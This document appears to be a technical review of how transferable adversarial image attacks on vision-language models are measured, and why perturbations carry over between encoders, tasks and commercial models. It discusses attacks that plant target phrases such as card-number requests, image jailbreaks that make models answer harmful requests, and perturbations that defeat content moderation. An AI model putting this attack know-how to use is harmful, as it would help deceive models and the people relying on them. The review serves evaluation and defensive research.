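| Attack | Captioning | Detection | Region | Localisation | Average | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption loss (Attack-Bard) | 93.5 | 24.1 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 45.5 | 2.3 | 21.3 |
| Detection loss | 45.1 | 82.7 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 62.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Region loss | 52.3 | 54.8 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 14.6 | 42.0 |
| Localisation loss | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.7 | 73.6 | 37.9 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
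| MF-ii | 57.1 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 4.4 | 26.4 |
| CRAFT | 76.5 | 56.5 | 84.9 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 23.8 | 47.1 |

If Attack-Bard's successes at the four tasks were independent, its joint rate would be 0.935 × 0.241 × 0.346 × 0.296 = 0.023. The measured rate is 0.213, about nine times as high, so the successes cluster on the same images. The joint rate cannot exceed the rate for the weakest task, detection, and it is already close to that limit of 0.241. Raising the success rate on captions from, say, 50 to 93.5 per cent could therefore hardly have increased the joint rate.

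Clustering can also appear because some images are easier to attack, so it does not prove that one change in the encoder caused all four errors. If an attack succeeds at each task on 90 per cent of easy images and 10 per cent of hard ones, independently within each group, and the groups are equally large, then each task has a success rate of 50 per cent. Ignoring the groups, one would expect the attack to succeed at all four tasks on 6 per cent of images, but it would actually do so on about 33 per cent. CrossVLAD has easier and harder cases, because CRAFT generally did better when replacing one animal with another, or one vehicle with another, than when replacing furniture with electronics.

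Attacks with similar averages can have very different joint rates. The averages for the attacks on detection and region categorisation differ by half a point, but their joint rates differ by more than ten. The region attack's joint rate is only 5.1 points below CRAFT's, so a task-loss attack can generalise fairly well if its task depends on what the object is. CRAFT's success depends mainly on having the object's location. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same loss to the features of the whole image, the joint rate fell from 47.1 to 15.0 per cent.

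Some of the published numbers are wrong. The paper prints an average of 30.8 per cent for Attack-Bard, but the four rates average 45.5. CRAFT's results on another model, UnifiedIO-2, cannot all be correct. An image counted in CTSR-3 has at least three successes, and one also counted in CTSR-4 has a fourth. With a CTSR-3 of 65.2 per cent and a CTSR-4 of 48.5 per cent, the four rates must add up to at least 3 × 65.2 + 48.5 = 244.1, but they add up to 240.4.

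A later test on CrossVLAD raises doubts about how well these results reproduce. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a joint rate of 44.3 per cent on Florence-2 for their own attack and 35.5 per cent for CRAFT. But Zhao and colleagues had measured 47.1 per cent for CRAFT with a budget of 16/255, half the 32/255 that Lin and colleagues state. The other baselines have the same scores in both papers, including the incorrect average, so Lin and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier test, which used the smaller budget. It is therefore unclear whether the new attack is better than CRAFT.

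Joint rates also differed more than averages in Lin and colleagues' own tests. Replacing one search algorithm with another raised the average only from 69.3 to 69.8 per cent, but raised the joint rate from 39.1 to 44.3 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues argue that attackers need joint success because they cannot predict which instruction the model will receive. But an attacker who faces one unknown task needs only that task to fail, so the chance of success is the average of the separate rates, weighted by how likely each task is. The joint rate matters more when a system runs several tasks on the same image, for example when it uses a detector to check a caption. CrossVLAD also allows a new perturbation for each image, so a high score does not show that one perturbation works on many images.

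### Relative drops and guessing

The relative drop puts different scores on one scale, but the scores still have different lower limits. Suppose a model answers 84 per cent of a balanced set of yes/no questions correctly. If an attack removes all the visual information, the model can still get about 50 per cent right by guessing, a relative drop of about 40 per cent. A captioning score can fall by nearly 100 per cent under the same attack, because it is very hard to guess what an unseen picture shows.

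One remedy is to measure the fall relative to the guessing score g:

corrected drop = (s_clean − s_adv) / (s_clean − g).

If the attack lowers the model's accuracy to 55 per cent, the ordinary relative drop is 35 per cent and the corrected drop is 85 per cent. Pulfer and colleagues address a similar problem with relative efficiency, which divides the attack's damage by the damage a task-specific attack does.

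Open-ended questions have no obvious baseline score for guessing. A tester could estimate one by asking the same model the same questions about a blank or unrelated image. Without this control, it is unclear how much of LLaVA-1.5-7B's remaining accuracy on VQAv2 under VEAttack came from guessing.

The F1 score on POPE needs even more care, because it depends on how often the model answers "yes". On a balanced set, a model that ignores the picture and says "yes" to a random share q of the questions has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of q, so

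F1 = q / (q + 0.5).

On this measure, a model that always answers "yes" scores 67 per cent, one that does so at random half the time scores 50 per cent, and one that does so a fifth of the time scores 29 per cent. VEAttack left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a score of 42.8, which a model could get by randomly answering "yes" to 37 per cent of the questions. A score below 50 therefore doesn't show that the attack steered the model towards wrong answers.

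The clean score also affects the comparison. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that changes about 1 per cent of an image's pixels, along two crossing lines. On question answering, the attack lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 45.0 to 14.3 and that of one version of BLIP-2 from 54.0 to 19.8. BLIP-2 lost more points (34.2 against 30.7), but OpenFlamingo lost a larger share of its score (68 against 63 per cent) because it started lower. Which model seems more vulnerable depends on the measure, so readers need both the clean and attacked scores.

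### Disruption and chosen content

An attack may change a model's answer without producing anything the attacker wanted. In VisInject, Liu and Lao scored these two effects separately. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they tried to make four open models produce one of seven phrases, such as a web address or a request for a card number. They then compared each model's answers to the same question about the clean and the altered picture.

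They measured disruption in two ways. A program counted an answer as changed if its text was less than 85 per cent similar to the clean answer, and a language model judged whether the meaning had changed substantially. The same model also checked answers for the target phrase or anything related to it. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Victim | Text changed | Meaning changed | Any trace of the target |
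|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6 | 63.0 | 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All 6,615 pairs of answers | 66.4 | 46.6 | 0.8 |

Only 50 answers contained any trace of the target. In 19 of these, the model produced the target phrase or something of the same kind, such as "account number" instead of "card number". Traces were most common for a scanned bill and a screenshot of code. Liu and Lao describe the gap between disruption and injection as roughly 90-fold, but they compare the program's disruption score with the judge's injection score. The gap is about 62-fold when the judge's scores are used for both.

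The overall disruption rate of 66.4 per cent averages three models that changed almost every answer and one, BLIP-2, that changed none, so no single model has a rate near it. This mixture also explains why using more surrogates appears to help. Disruption rose from 50.0 to 66.2 to 74.7 per cent as the number of surrogates rose from two to three to four, but the victims in each test were the surrogates themselves. BLIP-2 therefore made up a half, then a third, then a quarter of the victims, and its shrinking share accounts for the whole increase, even if the attack became no stronger on any model.

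The very low injection rate may also be specific to this attack. Liu and Lao passed their optimised picture through AnyAttack's generator, which was trained to convey pictures rather than exact phrases. CroPA, by contrast, often forced an exact reply. Two scores are still needed, whatever the size of the gap.

*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) tests images altered to mislead a classifier on captioning and question-answering models, and checks whether the caption or answer describes the target as an object in the scene. For visible-light images, the strongest attack achieved this in 29.9 per cent of captions and 23.4 per cent of answers to object-recognition questions. The judge did not count the target if the output mentioned it only as a printed motif, which matters because this attack places a logo in the picture.

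### Language models as judges

Scores based on shared words can miss a change of meaning, because a caption that replaces "dog" with "cat" may otherwise be nearly identical to the correct one. Hu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 mark captions for consistency with the picture and answers for correctness. Under XSPA, the caption score fell from 78.6 to 46.4 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 70.2 to 11.6 on OpenFlamingo.

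To check the judge, they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini mark the same 60 outputs for each task. For question answering, the two agreed on 93.3 per cent of items. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.815, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64 per cent of items.

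The judges agreed much less about captions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.58, and GPT-4's were on average 3.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 30. A constant difference would cancel out when comparing clean and attacked captions, but the modest correlation means the judges also disagreed about which captions were better. Hu and colleagues therefore treat their caption scores as secondary evidence, and state that agreement between two GPT models is not human validation.

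The VisInject paper makes a stronger claim on similar evidence. It reports kappas of 0.64 for disruption and 0.77 for injection between its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a "human labeller" that was actually another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models may share biases that a person would not have, so these figures do not show how well the judge agrees with people.

A judge's mistakes can also change the ranking of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case involving jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce forbidden content. The attack that had appeared to be the best ranked worst after correction for false positives.

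An appendix to the XSPA paper tests whether the attack succeeds on all three tasks for the same image, and the results are much less alarming than the main scores. Hu and colleagues selected 214 images for which the target was absent from the clean caption and from at least one clean answer. XSPA made CLIP choose the target category for 177 of them. The question-answering model gave at least one target answer for nine, and the captioning model mentioned the target for none, so the joint success rate was 0 per cent. With 214 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4 per cent.

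This test is stricter than CrossVLAD because each task runs on a different model, so the perturbation has to transfer between models as well as tasks. The captioning model was also the BLIP-2 version whose caption score XSPA had lowered least in the main test, so another captioning model might have mentioned the target sometimes. The main scores show damage to all three tasks, but not that the tasks fail in the same way on the same image.

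### Overlap in datasets, models and tuning

Different datasets can contain similar pictures. VQAv2 and OK-VQA use photographs from COCO, so moving from COCO captions to either dataset changes the task but not the kind of picture. CrossVLAD also takes its photographs from COCO's training set, so some victim models may have seen them in training. Flickr30k is a separate collection, but like COCO it contains everyday photographs from Flickr. Computing an attack on one and testing it on the other therefore doesn't show whether it works on medical scans, satellite pictures or documents.

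The choice of images can affect the result as much as the choice of attack. On average, XSPA caused classification errors on 51 per cent of 300 COCO images, 56 per cent of 1,000 COCO images and 95 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images. On OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the rate was 59 per cent for the smaller COCO set and 79 per cent for the larger one. Sampling error for 300 images is normally less than six points, so the two sets probably differ in how hard their images are to attack.

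Victims also often resemble the surrogates, which can raise the success rate. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the attack on LLaVA succeeded on 55.4 per cent of images when the surrogate was CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses, and on 19.6 per cent when it was a DINOv2 encoder. An average over several victims therefore depends on how many of them use an encoder similar to the surrogate.

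The effect of using a surrogate from the same model family as the victim is harder to assess in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Its per-image attack, IAU-FOA, has InternVL3-1B among its surrogates and InternVL3-78B among its victims. The attack succeeded on 87.1 per cent of pictures against InternVL3-78B and 82.3 per cent against the similarly large Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But M-Attack, run with the same surrogates, did worse on InternVL3-78B (44.0 per cent) than on the Qwen model (57.1 per cent). Including a surrogate from the victim's family therefore does not guarantee easier transfer, and measuring its effect would require a test without InternVL3-1B.

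Researchers can also tune an attack on the models they use to test it. Jia and colleagues chose three of IAU-FOA's settings by comparing success rates on six commercial models, then reported its main results on the same six. An attacker without access to those models could not have done this. Jia and colleagues later tested the attack on five newer commercial models they had not used for tuning. IAU-FOA's average success rate fell from 75.0 to 66.7 per cent, but the rates of two rival attacks fell further, by 12.0 and 13.7 points. The tuning therefore does not seem to explain IAU-FOA's lead.

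Image selection again affected the results. On the first six models, IAU-FOA succeeded on 85.5 per cent of pictures in a set of 100 pairs and 75.0 per cent in the full set of 1,000. The two rival attacks' success rates also differed by about ten points between the sets, so comparing a result on one set with a result on the other would be misleading.

Results can differ even more between papers. AnyAttack averaged 0.6 per cent on the first six commercial models. Shahgir and colleagues measured a similar 0.4 per cent, but the rates were far higher in the more lenient test by Sun and colleagues.

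### Which models the tests cover

Tests tend to cover either several tasks or new models, but not both. The table shows the tasks and some of the most recent victim models in four of the papers.

| Source | Tasks | Recent victims |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Captioning, detection, region categorisation, localisation | Florence-2, UnifiedIO-2 |
| Hu and colleagues (XSPA) | Classification, captioning, question answering | LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP |
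| *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* | Classification, captioning, question answering | LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP |
| Jia and colleagues | Short description | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash |

LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 date from 2023, and *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* still used all three in November 2026. They are convenient because their encoders are public and earlier papers provide results for comparison. But PA-Attack and VEAttack did much less damage to Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 than to LLaVA-1.5, so attack results on the older models don't reliably predict how well an attack would work on current ones.

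Newer commercial models are still vulnerable to targeted attacks made for a single picture. In August 2026, IAU-FOA succeeded on 55.7 to 61.4 per cent of pictures against three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6 per cent against Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which describes PRAFAttack, reports success rates of 69.2 per cent against Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent against Claude 4.7. The experiments that started PRAFAttack from SPARK's noise extended this testing to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

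Jia and colleagues asked every victim model to describe the image in no more than 25 words, so the success rates do not measure whether the attack also affects answers about colours, numbers or written text. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows answers from GPT-5, Gemini and Claude to three other prompts. These are selected examples, so they show that an attack can still work when the prompt is worded differently, but not how often it does.

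### What a sound test would report

Researchers would test a general perturbation by fixing the pattern before choosing the test images, questions and victim models. They would test a general method by stating what the attacker recomputes for each image, task and model. In both cases, a table recording success or failure for every image on every task would let readers calculate the success rate on each task, the success rate on all tasks together, and the task where the attack succeeds least often. With four tasks, each image has only 16 possible combinations of success and failure, so the table would be easy to publish.

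Each task also needs controls. A blank picture with the original question would show how much the model can guess from the question alone, and random noise within the same budget would show how often its answer changes without an attack. For targeted attacks, evaluators would report separately how often the answer is disrupted and how often the target appears, and people would check a sample of the judge's decisions.

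Results for victims that share an encoder or model family with a surrogate belong in a separate column from results for unrelated victims. Error margins would help readers judge small differences between attacks. For a success rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin is about ±10 percentage points with 100 images, ±6 with 300 and ±2 with 3,000. These margins cover only sampling error, so attacks would still need to be tested on the same images.

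Comparisons also have to account for computing time and strong older methods. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) retested more than a hundred attacks on image classifiers and found that some newer ones did not beat older ones. For example, AI-FGTM averaged 36.3 per cent across 13 models and defences, against 38.3 per cent for MI-FGSM, a simpler method that adds momentum to the gradient steps.

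Wang and colleagues also recommend saving altered images in a standard format such as PNG or JPEG before testing them. Many experiments keep pixel values as decimals, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. Rounding can change a value by up to 0.5, a quarter of a 2/255 budget. JPEG compression changes the image further, and it lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate on commercial models from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent.

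Commercial models can change without notice, so a model's name and the prompt are not enough to reproduce a result. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) recommends keeping the image pairs, random seeds, model version, settings and raw responses. Other researchers can then apply a different judge or threshold to the raw responses, even after the original model is no longer available.

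## Why perturbations carry over, and where they stop

An attack on CLIP's image encoder naturally disrupts every task that uses this encoder. A pattern computed on CLIP can also mislead a model whose encoder another company trained separately, which is harder to explain. Models can resemble each other in their weights, features or outputs, and each kind of resemblance predicts a different pattern of successes and failures.

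### Same weights, similar features or similar outputs

An attack can transfer between tasks because the models for those tasks share encoder weights. This gives no reason to expect it to transfer to an unrelated encoder. It also implies that the attack weakens as the user retrains the encoder, which fits Pulfer and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning removed most of the threat.

Separately trained encoders may still learn similar features because their training images and goals are similar. In that case, a perturbation should transfer best between encoders whose features are most alike. Huang and colleagues' gains from adding surrogates fit this explanation, since a perturbation that works on many encoders has to exploit what they have in common.

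Finally, two models may compute similar functions from pixels to outputs even if their internal features differ. A perturbation could then transfer between models built for the same task. It would transfer to a model built for a different task only if both models' outputs depended on the same content, such as which object is in the picture.

Two tasks that use the same encoder weights get the same features, so an attack that works on both is consistent with all three explanations and can't show which is right. The later rows of this table distinguish between them better.

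| Case | Same weights | Similar features | Similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another task on the same encoder | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer if both tasks need the same content |
| The same encoder after full fine-tuning | Weaker transfer | Transfer while the features stay similar | Transfer while the outputs stay similar |
| A separately trained encoder with similar features | No reason to expect it | Transfer | Transfer if the outputs are similar too |
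| A model with different features but the same outputs | No reason to expect it | No reason to expect it | Transfer |

### Directions that fool two models

Early evidence came from small classifiers. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the perpendicular directions in pixel space that fool one model and checked how many also fool another. The more such directions each model has, the more likely the two sets are to overlap.

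Their method starts from the gradient g. A small perturbation r raises the loss by about g · r, so the best perturbation of a given size points along g. Suppose a perturbation fools the model if it achieves at least a fraction α of that best rise. Then at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can succeed, because the squares of their fractions add up to at most 1. If a fifth of the best rise is enough, up to 25 such directions can work.

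Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits. They found an average of 44.3 directions per image that fooled the first network, and 24.9 of these also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.2 and 2.2. The first pair shared many more of these directions than the second, although both pairs had learned the same task.

They also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries lie. They crossed the first network's boundary after moving an average distance of 1.64 from a digit in the direction that fools that network. The second network's boundary was only 0.32 from that point. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had been through adversarial training, which uses altered images to make a model more robust. The perturbations they used had size 5, which is easily large enough to cross both boundaries in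 either case.

Some of this similarity comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each digit towards the other class using the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. They needed no model to compute this perturbation, yet it lowered the accuracy of four kinds of classifier from at least 98 per cent to between 39 and 76 per cent. The convolutional network was the least affected.

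But models with similar accuracy on ordinary images do not always share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. A linear model cannot use this difference, but a quadratic model, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can use it to classify the images perfectly. Before the change, more than 60 per cent of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other.

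### Equal outputs from rotated features

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) separates features from outputs mathematically. The aim was to explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between vision-language models in two 2024 papers, one led by Schaeffer and one by Rando, even though text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

Their first network turns an image x into H features, φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

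f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second network has transformed features and compensates in its weights:

f̃(x) = w̃ · φ̃(x), where φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

The matrix Q can be any invertible transformation, such as a rotation. Its effects cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every possible image. That includes altered images, so for any change δ to the pixels,

f̃(x + δ) = f(x + δ).

Every pixel attack therefore transfers perfectly, whatever loss the attacker used to find it. This half of the proof follows directly from the assumption that the networks agree on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones.

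Suppose the attacker adds a change d directly to the features. The first network's output changes by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd), which is generally different. For example, suppose there are two features and w = (2, 0), so the first network's output depends only on the first feature. The change d = (−1, 0) lowers that output by 2. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network's output depends only on the second feature, so the same change does not affect it.

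For a random rotation, Gupta and colleagues calculate the transfer ratio R, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first. They assume that the attacker has found the most harmful feature change of a given size for the first network. R is then the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated version. Its average is zero, because the change is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Ignoring the sign, its expected size is

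E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH)).

The typical ratio R is about 0.025 for H = 1,024, the length of the patch vectors in LLaVA's encoder, and about 0.012 for the 4,096 numbers per patch that LLaVA's alignment layer produces. With 1,024 features, the paper's bound gives at most a 1.2 per cent chance that R is as large as 0.1 in either direction. The typical ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of H, so halving it takes four times as many features. Only the chance of a large ratio falls exponentially as H grows, although Gupta and colleagues write that the harm itself does.

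Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran an experiment. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random seed, to about 95 per cent accuracy. From 20 images of one class, they computed universal perturbations meant to make the classifiers choose a specific different class. They added some to the pixels and others to the output of an inner layer.

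The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they were not designed to attack. The feature perturbations worked on the classifiers they were designed to attack but rarely on others. Those added at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' features are still similar there.

The pixel half of this experiment is an easy test of transfer, because all ten classifiers have the same architecture and training data, and the perturbations were allowed to be large. Their limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, and on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 even the smallest would be 64/255. Optimising against up to seven classifiers at once made no clear difference, whereas larger pools of CLIP encoders brought gains. The classifiers may be so similar that one surrogate already represents the others well.

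### A feature loss still changes pixels

This proof does not rule out transfer for VEAttack and similar methods, even though they compute their loss on the encoder's features. The proof concerns an attacker who could copy a feature change from one network into another. In these methods the attacker alters only pixels, and the victim's encoder then computes its own features from the altered image.

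For the two networks in the proof, a feature-loss attack transfers perfectly. If Q is a rotation, it also leaves the cosine between any two feature vectors unchanged:

cos(Q⁻¹φ(x + δ), Q⁻¹φ(x)) = cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x)).

VEAttack's loss would therefore have the same value and the same gradients on both networks, so an attacker would compute the same perturbation from either.

This affects how researchers should measure whether two models have similar features. One option is to take the cosine between the two models' vectors for the same input. Another is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how a set of inputs is arranged in each feature space. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' features for the same inputs, with the average subtracted, then

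CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

Rotating one model's features lowers the cosine but leaves CKA at 1. The cosine is therefore more relevant to an attacker who inserts features directly, and CKA to one who alters pixels.

Experiments on language models by Gupta and colleagues support the first half of this distinction. They optimised 80 artificial word vectors to make a model answer harmful requests, then inserted the same vectors into other models. This failed between independently trained models, whose features had an average cosine below 0.05, even though CKA was as high as 0.99 for some pairs. It often succeeded between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, which had cosines above 0.9. (The CKA formula in their appendix omits the subtraction of the average, which can inflate the score when all features share a large common part.)

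### Whether an image acts like a feature change

Gupta and colleagues go further, arguing that images behave like feature changes in adapter-based models such as LLaVA. On this view, text is the language model's real input, while images reach it as vectors from an encoder and an alignment layer. Those components differ from model to model, so an image made to control one language model has a different meaning in another.

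They tested the text half of this argument on 16 models from the Prismatic collection, which combines various image encoders and language models. They optimised a text suffix on two models at a time and tried it on the other 14, without any image input. Success on the unseen models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and tended to be higher when their language model came from the same family as those used for optimisation. Earlier image jailbreaks had failed on unseen models from this collection, even when optimised on eight models at once.

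Gupta and colleagues then followed 100 CIFAR-10 images through the models. After the alignment layer, no two models had similar features. In the last layer of the language model, features were similar again between models that shared a language model. They also optimised noise on the alignment layer's output vectors, which bypasses the encoder, and this noise did transfer. They conclude that the alignment layer stops image jailbreaks from transferring.

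The paper's abstract instead describes this as transfer between models whose features are similar right after the alignment layer, but no pair of models measured had similar features there. Shared language-model weights may also account for some of the transfer. An attacker who can only alter the image cannot insert vectors after the alignment layer, so this method can be used to diagnose the failure but not to carry out an attack.

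Changes to an image do not always act like changes to features. If they did, perturbations computed only on CLIP encoders would rarely harm other adapter-based models. But X-Transfer's pattern, computed on 64 CLIP encoders, damaged captioning on four such models with different alignment layers, and MCRMO-Attack's patterns often made even GPT-4o describe a chosen target.

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues limit the claim to universal jailbreak images, which must make a model obey any harmful request. They suggest other image attacks transfer because those attacks change the visible meaning of the picture, aim for generally toxic output, or are built for one request instead of many. They do not know which of these differences matters most.

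The universal attacks show that neither universality nor faintness alone prevents transfer. The attacker's goal is the likelier reason that some attacks fail to transfer. Every competent vision-language model has to distinguish a dog from a ship, so an image that several encoders represent as a ship can mislead several models. But models don't learn in training to bypass their safety training in response to an image, so an image with that effect probably exploits quirks of one model.

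CroPA fits this account, since it tries to force an exact reply and rarely worked even on a model closely related to the one it was computed on. However, CroPA differs from X-Transfer in its surrogates and loss as well as its goal. To isolate the effect of the goal, researchers would have to compare an attack that changes the picture's apparent content with one that forces a fixed reply, using the same surrogates and budget for both.

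### Attention to different parts of the picture

*Grounding-Driven Attack* sets out two conditions that an attack on one encoder must meet to fool a different complete model. The altered pixels must disturb the victim model's encoder, and the disturbance must persist through the alignment layer and the language model strongly enough to change the answer.

The paper tests whether models use the same parts of a picture by comparing maps of how important each patch is. For each pair of maps, it calculates the rank correlation, which is 1 for the same ordering and about 0 for unrelated ones. It also takes the top 20 per cent of patches in each map and divides the number in both selections by the number in at least one. Two random selections would score about 0.04/0.36 = 0.11.

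Grad-ECLIP produces the text-guided map in this table by marking the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between a picture and its caption. SigLIP is another encoder trained on images and texts.

| Maps compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA and a smaller CLIP encoder | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA and the text-guided map | 0.33 | 0.22 |
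| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| VT-Attack's feature changes and the text-guided map | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The CLIP encoders and LLaVA thus emphasise the same patches no more often than expected by chance. The last row shows that VT-Attack, the earlier encoder attack, does not concentrate on the patches most relevant to the caption.

This mismatch cannot fully explain failed transfer, because VEAttack nearly destroys LLaVA's captions through the same CLIP encoder. When the weights are shared and the attack disturbs most patches, it hardly matters which patches LLaVA attends to. The mismatch probably matters more with a different encoder, where the attack disturbs the features less and has to reach the patches the model attends to.

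The paper's own attack gives larger pixel limits to the regions that the text-guided map marks as relevant. With M as the map, N as the number of pixels and ε as the average limit, pixel i can change by up to

rε + (1 − r) ε N · M_i / Σ_j M_j.

At r = 1, every pixel has the same limit. At r = 0.4 and ε = 8/255, a pixel in the relevant region can change by about 22/255 if that region covers a quarter of the picture evenly. The table gives the percentage of images for which the attacks made a model's description wrong, according to a judge model.

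| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VT-Attack | 46.0 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| Grounding-Driven Attack, equal limits | 48.8 | 31.2 | 35.4 |
| Grounding-Driven Attack, larger limits in relevant regions | 55.4 | 39.0 | 41.2 |

When both attacks have the same limits, the new attack does little better than VT-Attack. Most of its advantage comes from moving the budget to the relevant regions. This supports the idea that these regions matter, but the new attack also changes some pixels there by more than VT-Attack allows anywhere.

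Results with different surrogates support the explanation that perturbations carry over because the encoders learn similar features. Against LLaVA, the attack succeeded on 36.6 per cent of images when computed on a smaller CLIP encoder and 34.2 per cent when computed on SigLIP. Both rates fall between those for LLaVA's own type of encoder and for DINOv2. The paper gives no rate for clean images, so the judge might have rejected some of LLaVA's descriptions even without the attack.

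However, an attack's success depends on more than the type of encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have the same type, but OpenFlamingo was much easier to fool, as it was with X-Transfer. The attack's success rate on OpenFlamingo was 99.8 per cent.

When models answer questions about text in pictures, the pattern seems to reverse. The share of wrong answers rose from 51.2 to 64.2 per cent on LLaVA, but from 19.4 to 58.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder is unrelated to CLIP. This is weak evidence of transfer, because all eight attacks in the comparison, including those that barely affected descriptions, raised Qwen2.5-VL's error rate to between 53 and 58 per cent. The cause may be something the attacks share, such as general noise or a reduction in image size that makes small text unreadable. A test with random noise at the same resolution would show how much of the damage comes from the attacks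 themselves.

Attacks on commercial models succeeded far more often when they used several surrogates. With one surrogate, the attack succeeded on at most about 20 per cent of images against GPT-4o and Gemini, even at 16/255. With three CLIP encoders and random changes to the input during optimisation, the success rate was 80.0 per cent against GPT-4o, 66.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7 per cent against GPT-5.4. Attacks on CLIP can evidently carry over to these models, but a perturbation computed on a single encoder often fails to exploit what that encoder shares with them.

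### Fitting the surrogate's last layer

One reason for this failure may be that most attacks compare images only at the surrogate's last layer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* argues that this ties the perturbation too closely to one encoder. The paper used CKA to compare the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5 on 1,000 captioned COCO images. The surrogate and the victim were often most alike at layers before the last.

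The resulting attack, O-Attack, moves a picture towards a target picture in several late layers at once, including the last 15 blocks of the largest surrogate. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during optimisation (dropout) and penalises perturbations that work on some surrogates or crops but not on others. Like M-Attack, it optimises each image separately.

The table shows the effect of adding these parts one by one. Each figure is the average success rate, in per cent, on six commercial models at 16/255.

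| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7 |
| O-Attack's loss across surrogates and crops, without the other parts | 59.8 |
| With target captions added | 60.7 |
| With late layers added | 71.2 |
| With dropout added | 81.4 |

Using the late layers adds 10.5 points, about a quarter of the total 41.7-point improvement. The new loss adds 20.1 points without the late layers. Reliance on the last layer therefore explains part of the overfitting, but M-Attack's loss seems to be a larger problem. The three middle rows seem to come from a smaller set of pictures, since their results for each model are whole percentages. Comparisons between these rows and the first or last row are therefore less certain than comparisons among the middle rows.

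O-Attack is also strong evidence that shared weights are not the only reason perturbations carry over. Its surrogates are three public CLIP encoders, while the six victim models come from six different companies and are unlikely to use those exact encoders. The altered pictures still lowered the models' average accuracy on VQAv2 questions from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent. In content moderation, GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3 per cent of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1 per cent after it, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent. An attack that targets what a picture appears to show can therefore carry over to another model and another task at once.

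### Removing the part that belongs to the surrogate

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tried to isolate the part of a perturbation that depends on the surrogate. They computed perturbations on a CLIP transformer from ordinary photographs, random noise and the average of all images in the dataset, which shows almost nothing recognisable. They then added each perturbation to a real photograph.

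Perturbations made from noise or the average image could still fool the surrogate. But they kept much less of that success than perturbations made from photographs did when transferred to ALBEF and TCL, two retrieval models with a different design. They lost less on a convolutional version of CLIP. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of every perturbation exploits properties specific to the surrogate, whatever the picture shows.

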